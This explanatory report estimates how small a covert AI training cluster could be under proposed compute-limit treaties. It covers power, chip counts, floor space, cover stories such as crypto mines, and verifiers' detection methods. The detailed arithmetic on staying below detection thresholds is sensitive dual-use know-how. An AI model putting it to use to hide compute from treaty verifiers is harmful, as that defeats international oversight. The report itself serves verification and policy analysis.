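# How small an AI training cluster must be before it can pass as a crypto mine, a cloud data center or a factory

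## What a covert training run is and what a cover story must explain

Developers train large AI models on specialized chips, often many thousands wired together and running day and night for weeks or months. Because training needs so much hardware and electricity, several research groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the amount of computation a party could use to train a model. None of these agreements is in force. A standing objection is that a party could sign and then train in secret, and how serious that objection is depends largely on the size of the training site. A site that draws as much power as a city is hard to disguise, while a few servers in a back room attract no attention. Somewhere between those sizes, a training site could pass for something ordinary.

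Suppose a verifier, the government or international body that checks whether the parties keep to the agreement, finds a building that draws 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock, and the owner says it is a cryptocurrency mine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that such a load could power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) allows 32 MW for 20,000 chips, which would mean about 6,000 in this building. But the owner may well be telling the truth, because mines of this size are not unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW.

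### The units

A training run is any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its performance. The term covers the first long training on a large body of data and later rounds, known as post-training. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, uses the same chips, so the presence of AI hardware alone does not prove a violation.

The proposals measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. Analysts often express speed in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip, but they define the unit in two ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one H100e at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.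 The research organization Epoch AI uses the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second. An H100 equals one H100e under either definition, but other chips can score differently under the two, so H100e counts from different authors agree only roughly.

Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they achieve only a fraction of their top speed, called utilization. Parshall assumes 40 percent. At a more generous 50 percent, sixteen H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, or 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years.

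A cluster is a set of AI chips connected to work on one training run. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines it broadly, counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they share a workload over a network. Any cluster above 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a declared site, which is one that a government has reported to the verifier and opened to monitoring. Unreported sites are undeclared. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the 16 H100e limit.

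A covert run is a training run above the agreed limit that one party hides from the others. It can take place at an undeclared site, or at a declared site whose operator misreports what the chips are doing.

### Checking known sites and ruling out unknown ones

Parshall separates the two cases with terms from arms control. Correctness means that recorded chips do what their owners declared, and completeness means that no chips are missing from the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job similarly. Verifiers must confirm that declared uses comply with the rules and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

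An agreement needs ways to monitor declared capacity and to find hidden capacity, but most of the design work so far has gone into monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found that finding hidden capacity gets less attention. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect synchronous training, in which all the chips advance in step, and that hiding from such a meter is expensive. But someone must first identify the building where the meter should be installed.

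So the search for undeclared sites comes first. If it fails, Koopmanschap and Barten write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." They expect the search to fail before the rest of the regime as limits get stricter, because inspectors can watch a known chip under any limit, but smaller undeclared sites are harder to find.

Tracking only newly made chips would not be enough, because the chips already sold could train a dangerous model on their own. Existing chips also matter politically, according to Scher and colleagues, because the United States and China will each assume that the other is hiding some. Their draft gives each party 120 days to find its clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites.

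In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge the seabed a comparatively unlikely place for an undeclared site, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repair. They think underground sites, and sites on land disguised as industry, are more likely.

The value of a cover story depends partly on which sites the negotiators of an agreement decide that its parties must declare. Parshall treats both mines and data centers as declared compute, assuming that a treaty would open them to inspection. An owner who claims to run a mine would then be putting the building on the inspectors' list. Scher and colleagues would regulate AI chips, which do not include the single-purpose machines in a bitcoin mine. Under their proposal, the same claim would take the building off the list of places that inspectors routinely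 visit.

### The limits a covert run would break

The proposed limits on a single training run differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. They set the limit low partly because training methods keep improving. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues write in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that proposals often use 10^25 as an initial ceiling, and Koopmanschap and Barten list it as that plan's own ban. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) both set the limit at 10^27.

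The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose reporting and safety duties on developers of models above a certain size but still allow them to train those models. A reader of MIRI's online explanation of its limits cited both laws as an objection, because the 10^24 ban is well below anything regulators yet treat as the frontier.

| Proposal or law | Training total (FLOP) | Cluster size or speed | Effect |
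|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 16 H100e | Ban on larger runs; approval needed from 10^22; larger clusters only in declared sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e), cited as a common figure | Ceiling on training |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e) | Ban; license needed from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
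| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e) | Ban; license needed from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Reporting and safety duties |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None | Reporting and safety duties |

*The H100e figures for cluster speed use the 16-bit definition; on the 8-bit definition they would be half as large.*

How far the 10 MW building falls above or below the threshold varies widely from row to row. With 6,000 to 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about two days but would need four to seven years to pass 10^27. Its cluster is several hundred times the size at which the MIRI draft requires a cluster to be in a declared site. Under Aguirre's plan, it would need a license but would stay well below the cap on computing speed.

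By Parshall's estimate, a cluster at the 16-chip registration limit draws about 26 kilowatts (kW) at the meter, including cooling, which is about as much as twenty American households. MIRI itself says that a cluster this small "probably isn't reliably monitorable." MIRI therefore relies partly on the time a banned run would take. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach the banned total, and a run of that unprecedented length might be discovered before it finished. This protection doesn't apply to a party that runs many such clusters together or has a building like the supposed mine.

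### What makes a cover story plausible

A cover story is an innocent explanation for a site's building, power use and equipment. Even a slightly odd story can work if enough innocent sites show the same features to an outside observer.

Two of those features, average load and load factor, come from the electricity meter. Average load is a site's mean power draw over time. Load factor is the average load divided by the peak, so a site that draws full power day and night has a load factor near 1. Parshall puts the typical American business at about 0.5, because most use less power at night. A steady 10 MW load is therefore strong evidence against a claim that the site is an office park, but almost no evidence against a claim that it is a mine, since mines also run around the clock. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants draw power continuously too, and Koopmanschap and Barten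 conclude that at this scale "load magnitude alone does not identify a facility as AI-specific."

Under Bayes' rule, a verifier who sees some feature of a site should multiply the prior odds that it is a training site by a ratio. The ratio is how often training sites show the feature divided by how often innocent sites do.

Suppose, for illustration, that one of the 137 American mines is really a training site. The odds that any given site is the training site are 1 to 136, a chance of less than 1 percent. A verifier then checks one site's meter and finds a flat load. All 137 sites have a flat load, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

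A better sign, perhaps something about the cooling equipment, might appear at nine in ten training sites but only one in ten mines, a ratio of 9. The odds that an apparent mine with this sign is a training site would be 9 to 136, or a chance of about 6 percent, and around fourteen genuine mines would show the sign too. A second, equally good sign would raise the chance to 37 percent, but only if the two were independent. That condition is hard to meet, because heavier cooling plants and larger power connections tend to occur together whatever the building is for. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, regard satellite images and power records as independent channels, and they expect the two together to rule out more sites than either could alone.

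A visit would normally show whether a site is a mine or an AI cluster, since AI servers and mining machines are different equipment. The strength of a cover story therefore depends on how many innocent sites inspectors would have to visit before they reached the guilty one. A list of 137 mines is short enough to work through. The size of the cluster matters so much because the list grows as the power draw falls. Information from people can also shorten the list, for example when a whistleblower names a building before anyone has looked at a meter.

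The three usual cover stories have to explain different things. A crypto mine explains a steady electrical load and a lot of cooling at a site with few staff. A cloud data center explains nearly everything visible from outside, including the servers, but a verifier would look for AI chips in data centers first. Owners who call their site a factory have to explain more than its electricity use, because a factory takes in materials and ships products, and other people keep records of both.

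### The largest AI sites today

For comparison, the table below lists the four sites that rank in the top five for both power and computing capacity in Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026, which are based on satellite images, permits and other public documents. The power column shows IT power, which is the power capacity of the computing equipment alone.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
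|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI), Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene (Oracle), Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-largest computing capacity, because its Amazon chips do less work per watt than the newer Nvidia ones. Even an analyst who knows a site's exact power must therefore also know which chips it uses to estimate its compute. A utility's meter would show a different figure, because cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, while idle time and maintenance usually hold the average draw to 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

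The 96 sites in the catalog have a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. In September 2026, when the catalog had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the catalog's coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute. The hardware outside the catalog is not necessarily secret, but public sources have yet to locate it. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

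The 10 MW building is small compared with these sites. It has less than 1 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and a cluster at the 16-chip registration limit has about one seventy-thousandth. Few innocent facilities are as large as the largest AI sites. The largest American mines in the government count reach 500 MW, so an owner who claimed that a site like New Carlisle was a mine would be describing one twice as large as any in that count.

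## Engineering calculations: chips, power and floor space for a given training run

The hardware a training run needs depends on its size in FLOP, the chip used, the utilization and the duration. A verifier can start from an agreement's limit and calculate the smallest site that could break it in a given time, or start from a metered load, such as the supposed mine's 10 MW, and calculate how many chips it could be powering.

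The arithmetic has three steps:

- chips = total FLOP ÷ (top speed of one chip × utilization × seconds of training)
- power = chips × power per chip in its server × cooling overhead
- floor area = chips × floor area per chip

Parshall works through a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, on H100 chips in one place.

### From FLOP to chips

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second (teraFLOP/s), or about 792 trillion at 40 percent utilization. Parshall allows 740 days, or 64 million seconds, for the run, based on the limit on patience derived below. One chip performs about 5 × 10^22 operations in that time, so a run of 10^27 operations needs about 19,800 chips.

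The H100's top speed for ordinary 8-bit training is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, half the 3,958 that NVIDIA's data sheet lists for 8-bit numbers. The data sheet's figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of the work when enough of the numbers are zero. Without it, the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page notes, speeds are half as high. The data sheet also lists 1,979, but as the speed for 16-bit numbers with sparsity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center catalog uses the 8-bit speed without sparsity because, to Epoch's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

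### From chips to megawatts

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. But eight of them share a server with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and the manufacturer rates the whole server at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. That rating is a maximum for sizing cables and circuit breakers, and a working server draws less.

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model with 13 billion parameters. A stress test that pushed the chips, processors and memory as hard as possible reached 8.48 kW. Both figures come to about 1 kW per chip.

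Readings from a single server don't include the heavy traffic between servers in a training cluster. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brookhaven readings with published benchmark runs, some on many connected servers of the same type. Even the most demanding jobs averaged no more than 76 percent of the servers' rated power. Parshall rounds this up to 80 percent, which again gives about 1 kW per chip.

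Inefficient training reduces a server's power draw only modestly. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier on small batches of data, the chips were busy only 36 percent of the time, but the server drew 4.68 kW, compared with 1.86 kW when idle. With larger batches it drew 6.26 kW but finished in 5 hours instead of 26, using a quarter of the energy. Busy time is different from utilization as defined earlier. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still perform fewer than half the operations listed on its data sheet, so a run at 40 percent utilization can draw close to full power.

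Parshall estimates that cooling adds 30 to 110 percent to the servers' own power draw and uses 60 percent, for a total of 1.6 kW per chip. The 19,800 chips then draw 32 MW, as much as 26,000 American homes. The 60 percent figure is probably too high for a site this large. Epoch AI cites an industry average of 44 percent for cooling and other overhead at data centers of 30 MW or more, and 9 percent at Google's data centers. At 44 percent, the site would draw 28 MW.

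### From chips to square meters

Parshall allows at least 4,000 square meters for the 20,000 chips and more than 1,000 for their cooling equipment. That is about 0.25 square meters per chip with cooling included, and the whole site would be smaller than a soccer field. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 chips in roughly 2,000 square meters, the same 0.2 square meters per chip that Parshall allows without cooling equipment. They also note that about 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

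Rack counts are a useful check on floor space. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for the eight-chip server advise against putting more than four in a rack, because of the heat. At four per rack, 20,000 chips fill 625 racks, and Parshall's 4,000 square meters leave 6.4 for each. A rack covers about one square meter, and most of the space is for aisles, networking and electrical equipment, so a tightly planned hall could be smaller. A hall with weak cooling could be much larger, because NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* explains that it must spread the same servers over more racks. With two servers per rack and the same space per rack, the hall would need 8,000 square meters.

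Floor area is therefore the least certain of the three results and the least useful to a verifier, because 5,000 square meters is an ordinary size for a warehouse. The building's 32 MW power connection would be unusual for a warehouse.

### Cluster sizes for the proposed limits

The table applies Parshall's assumptions to four amounts of training compute. It includes columns for 90 days, because large commercial runs have often lasted up to about that long, and for 740 days, to cover a developer willing to wait much longer.

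| Training total (FLOP) | Where this limit appears | H100s, 90 days | Power, 90 days | Floor area, 90 days | H100s, 740 days | Power, 740 days | Floor area, 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 160 | 260 kW | 40 m² | 20 | 32 kW | 5 m² |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues; EU AI Act | 1,600 | 2.6 MW | 400 m² | 200 | 320 kW | 50 m² |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | 16,200 | 26 MW | 4,100 m² | 2,000 | 3.2 MW | 500 m² |
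| 10^27 | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 162,000 | 260 MW | 41,000 m² | 19,800 | 32 MW | 5,000 m² |

*H100s at 1,979 teraFLOP/s and 40 percent utilization, with 1.6 kW and 0.25 square meters per chip including cooling.*

At 10^24 FLOP, a developer willing to train slowly needs three servers, which fit in one rack. At 10^27 FLOP, a developer who wants to finish quickly needs a site with about one-seventh of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Each run would violate at least one proposed ban. Only three of the eight combinations exceed 10 MW, above which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images to reliably reveal a data center.

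At these rates, a run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 560 gigawatt-hours whether it takes three months or two years. A longer run draws less power but gives the verifier more time to notice it.

### Why published estimates differ

Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 10 MW for 10,000 chips, or 1 kW per chip, while Parshall gives 1.6 kW. Parshall's figure is higher because it includes cooling, whereas the lower one covers only the servers. Parshall's is therefore the better guide to the electricity a utility's meter would record.

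The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic matters more. Chips run 16-bit operations at half the speed, so the same total number of operations takes twice as many chips, twice the power and twice the floor area. The proposed limits count operations regardless of precision, so a developer using 8-bit numbers reaches a given limit sooner. Many real runs probably fall between the two cases, because parts of the training need the more precise numbers.

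Rated power is a third source of disagreement. Analysts often multiply a server's rated power by the length of a run, since the rating is public and meter readings seldom are. Newkirk and colleagues found that this method was off by 27 to 37 percent on the jobs they examined, while their own model, which estimates power from the operations a server performs, was off by about 11 percent. Epoch AI also starts from rated power, but to estimate a site's peak capacity. It adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other overhead, which gives 1.7 to 2.0 kW for an H100. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the average draw would be 1.0 to 1.6 kW per chip, so Parshall's figure is at the top of Epoch AI's implied range.

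The next table changes one assumption at a time in the example of 10^27 FLOP over 740 days.

| Assumption changed | H100s | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Parshall's example) | 19,800 | 32 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 39,500 | 63 |
| 50 percent utilization | 15,800 | 25 |
| 30 percent utilization | 26,300 | 42 |
| Servers only, no cooling (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 19,800 | 20 |
| Cooling adds 30 percent | 19,800 | 26 |
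| Cooling adds 110 percent | 19,800 | 41 |
| Rated instead of measured server power | 19,800 | 40 |
| Peak capacity (Epoch AI) | 19,800 | 34–40 |

Each change scales the other entries in the size table by the same proportion, and some changes can be combined. The run needs about 21 MW with 50 percent utilization and light cooling, and about 81 MW with 16-bit arithmetic and rated power. That fourfold range is smaller than the effect of extending the run from 90 to 740 days, which shrinks the site about eightfold, and smaller than the tenfold step between rows of the size table. An analyst estimating the size of a covert site should therefore first consider which limit applies and how long the other side would wait.

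At the lowest limit, however, small differences in assumptions can decide whether the rules work. MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 unregistered H100s assumes 50 percent utilization. At 40 percent, the chips would need 914 days, or about five years if they also used 16-bit arithmetic.

A verifier who estimates the number of chips from a meter reading should assume low power per chip, to avoid undercounting. A grid planner would assume the opposite, to avoid overloading a line. At 2 kW per chip, the 10 MW building holds about 5,000 H100s, and at 1.3 kW it holds 7,700. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they would raise the possible computing capacity further.

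### How long a covert developer would wait

A developer who could wait forever could exceed any limit on training compute with a handful of chips. In practice, a developer whose training run takes too long would have done better to start later with better tools. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formula.

They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much computation as possible by a deadline. Let g_H be the yearly growth rate of the computation that a dollar buys. A developer who buys chips at time S and trains until the deadline D gets an amount proportional to

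e^(g_H × S) × (D − S).

Starting later makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. The product is greatest when g_H × (D − S) = 1, so the best run length is 1/g_H. At the rate of hardware improvement that Sevilla and colleagues used, 0.281 a year, that is about 3.6 years.

Hardware is only one reason to wait. Training methods improve (g_S), so a later run gets more out of each operation, and budgets grow (g_I), so a later run can buy more chips. The rates add up, and the longest run worth starting is

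T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I).

Each g is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Parshall puts recent growth at 1.37 times a year for hardware, 3 times for methods and 3.5 times for budgets. The logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which sum to 2.67, so T is 0.37 years, or about 4.5 months. At those rates a 740-day run would be a serious mistake, because a rival with the same deadline who waited and trained only for the last 4.5 months would have about fifteen times as much effective computation.

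An effective agreement would change these numbers. For a regime like MIRI's, Parshall uses growth rates from Robi Rahman, a researcher who has modeled distributed training under such limits: 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for methods and 3 percent for budgets. With these rates, the sum falls to 0.49 and T rises to 740 days.

The treaty makes the verifier's job harder because, by slowing progress, it removes a developer's main reason to hurry and so makes a smaller site practical. At today's pace, the smallest cluster that could sensibly attempt 10^27 FLOP has about 107,000 H100s and draws 170 MW. Under the treaty, it has 19,800 and draws 32 MW. If the treaty held the improvement of methods to 20 percent a year, T would be about 3.7 years and the cluster would shrink to 10,800 chips and 17 MW. The compensating benefit is that the computation needed for a dangerous model also falls more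 slowly.

Analysts disagree about whether to count budget growth. Epoch AI leaves it out of a later estimate, arguing that a developer can add new chips partway through a run instead of waiting for the money. With methods improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, Epoch AI gets a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. That is almost twice Parshall's figure for recent growth rates. Under a treaty the disagreement hardly matters, since dropping a budget term of 3 percent a year lengthens T only from 740 to about 790 days. If a party could buy no new chips and had only better methods to wait for, T would still be only about 900 days. Improvement in methods makes up more than four-fifths of the sum of the three growth rates. It is also the rate that Sevilla and colleagues consider most uncertain, and nobody has observed how fast it would be under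 a ban.

In their formula, Sevilla and colleagues assume a developer who wants the most computation for the money and is competing with others who want the same. A covert developer may have other priorities. A government that feared discovery above all might accept an outdated model in exchange for a smaller site. It might also find ways to adopt better methods during the run, which would weaken the case for starting later. Over four years instead of two, the 10^27 run would need about 10,000 chips and 16 MW. So 740 days is a reasonable planning figure, but a verifier shouldn't assume that nobody would try a longer run.

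Commercial practice gives little evidence about such long runs. According to Epoch AI, training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. A two-year covert run would be more than twice that long.

### What the size of one run leaves out

All these figures are for a single run that works the first time and never stops. Parshall calls the assumption of constant uptime generous to the evader. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 19,800 chips would have about nine a day. Most interruptions are short, but if together they took up a tenth of the running time, the operator would need 22,000 chips to finish on schedule. The site would also need technicians, since Parshall estimates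 about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, or more than 1,200 a year in total.

Sevilla and colleagues point out that errors and bugs can force developers to throw away half-finished runs, and a covert developer whose run failed after a year would lose half of the planned time.

Developers also run many experiments before a large run to choose the model's design and data mix. Suppose failed runs and experiments together take as much computation as the final run. The project would need twice as many chips, or four years on the original cluster. The true ratio could be higher or lower. A party that copies published methods has less to test, and an experiment below the agreed limit would not break the agreement.

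Running the finished model also takes chips, few for a small team studying it but many for a government using it across an army or an economy. This use can become large. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that commercial demand for the text models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The cluster that trained a covert model would be the obvious place to run it, so the building would probably keep drawing power after training ended, giving the verifier more than 740 days to find it.

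## Trend estimates: how better chips and training methods shrink the cluster

The site sizes so far are based on H100 chips, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, and on fixed training totals. Two trends will make them outdated. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a run of a given size draws less power. Better training methods produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. Only the chip trend shrinks the site needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but better methods weaken any limit set in FLOP, because developers can train a more capable model without exceeding it.

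### More operations per watt

Parshall's rate of hardware improvement, 1.37-fold a year, measures computation per dollar, but a verifier reading an electricity meter needs the growth in computation per watt. Epoch AI's records of the largest sites imply that this grows about 1.4-fold a year. If the record for power doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, power grows 2.3-fold a year and capacity 3.3-fold. Both doubling times are rounded to whole months, so the true rate of growth per watt could be from about 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

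Server ratings lead to a similar result. Parshall compares the eight-chip H100 server with two servers from NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell: the eight-chip, air-cooled B200 server and the four-chip, liquid-cooled GB200 NVL4. The table extends the comparison to two of the runs from the previous section.

| Server | Rated power | Computing speed | Power at the meter per H100e | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^27 FLOP in 740 days |
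|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10.2 kW | 8 H100e | 1.6 kW | 26 MW | 32 MW |
| B200 | 14.3 kW | 18 H100e | 1.0 kW | 16 MW | 20 MW |
| GB200 NVL4 | 6 kW | 9 H100e | 0.85 kW | 14 MW | 17 MW |

*Servers at 80 percent of rated power, with 60 percent added for cooling.*

NVIDIA announced Blackwell two years after the H100. In that time, rated power per H100e fell by nearly half for the liquid-cooled server, again about 1.4-fold a year, and by somewhat less for the air-cooled one. The GB200 figures are probably a little high, because liquid cooling usually adds less than 60 percent.

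Parshall thinks the newer chips help an evader little overall, because the most efficient designs need specialized cooling equipment instead of ordinary air conditioning. That is a good argument about small sites, but it is weaker for a site with thousands of chips, which needs a purpose-built cooling plant anyway. With the newer chips, the supposed mine drawing 10 MW could hold 10,000 to 12,000 H100e instead of 6,000. The newer chips also make the smallest clusters harder to notice. A single B200 server, at 18 H100e, exceeds the registration limit of 16 H100e in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but it draws 18 kW, compared with 26 kW for sixteen H100s.

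Some future gains may apply only to low-precision arithmetic. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov says NVIDIA's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips are only twice as fast. A Rubin cluster that counted as 16 H100e under the draft treaty's 16-bit definition would then count as 35 under the 8-bit definition.

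An agreement would slow this trend for a covert developer, however much chip design improved. Once verifiers track every new chip from the factory, a hidden site must rely mostly on chips made before tracking began. The newest generation of those chips therefore determines a covert cluster's power draw for years, so the calculations below hold the chips fixed.

### Fewer operations for the same capability

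Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute that a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If one model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another matched it a year later with 3 × 10^25, efficiency rose threefold. Deciding when two models match is hard because developers rarely test old and new models on the same tasks, and most tests soon become too easy to separate them.

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analyzed hundreds of published language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite its result as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. That averages 2.5-fold a year, a little under the threefold that Parshall and Epoch AI use for recent growth. The estimate may be too high, because the developers with the best methods also tended to have the most compute,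 which makes it hard to separate their effects. Gundlach and colleagues mention an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the total gain by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly rate to about twofold.

A newer estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale, by fitting 1,324 test results to the formula

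score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

The next step separates compute from method:

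C = k × ln F + b.

Here F is the training total in FLOP, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a method and differ only in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

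Each of those three families has only four models, and their estimates differ widely. Two give rates of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family with the highest rate but had no strong reason to drop it. They also tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, and got about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This estimate is arguably more relevant to a verifier, because a covert developer short of chips would want the most efficient method available, even if nobody had yet used it for a record-breaking model.

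### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Estimates like these depend on knowing how much compute went into each model, which the leading companies usually keep secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less. Anthropic says outside estimates have typically been too high. If the data behind the efficiency estimates contain the same error, recent methods are more efficient than those estimates imply, and the true rate of progress is higher.

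According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the total includes post-training. This matters because companies now put heavy computation into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what works. The total still covers only one run and leaves out the experiments before it, though Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The statement therefore implies that a 26 MW site could handle the final run for a frontier model, but the research program behind that run was much larger.

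The statement is also limited to "most" released models. Nesov reads it as consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports three unreleased internal models, whose training totals Anthropic has not given. Two of them, from September and November, score higher than any released Claude model.

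Even so, the statement implies that the bans at 10^27 FLOP in Aguirre's plan and in *A Narrow Path* would permit most, and perhaps all, of today's Claude models, and that California's threshold of 10^26 misses many of them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended since June that the threshold for large developers' duties be lowered to 10^25. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

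backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The example was Plan A, a proposal that would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that every cluster large enough to use them is under monitoring. If frontier training takes fewer chips than the planners believed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter drew the conclusion that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

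Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that appeared later in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. Both assumptions are guesses. Nesov had earlier put some of the Opus models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and revised the estimate after Anthropic's statement.

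A covert developer would also have to know the training methods. Anthropic's are trade secrets, so a government project working from published research would presumably need more than 10^26 FLOP to match a Claude model that took 10^26. Anthropic keeps that advantage only until its methods leak or others publish or rediscover them.

### When the site drops below 10 MW

Take a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today, roughly that of a frontier model from 2026. With H100s, a 90-day run draws 26 MW. If the required compute falls by a factor of g each year and the chips stay the same, the power falls at the same rate, and the years until it reaches a level P are

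t = ln(26 MW ÷ P) ÷ ln g.

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold for satellite detection is a natural level to test. If the site's power demand falls threefold a year, it reaches 10 MW in about 10 months. If demand falls sixfold a year, it takes about 6 months. At the 1.5-fold annual rate that Parshall takes from Rahman for a world under treaty, it takes 28 months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Below 10 MW | 10^25 FLOP, 2.6 MW | 10^24 FLOP, 260 kW |
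|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | Stricter research ban (illustration) | 63 months | 12.6 years | 25 years |
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's treaty rate | 28 months | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 2-fold | Historical estimate cut tenfold | 17 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
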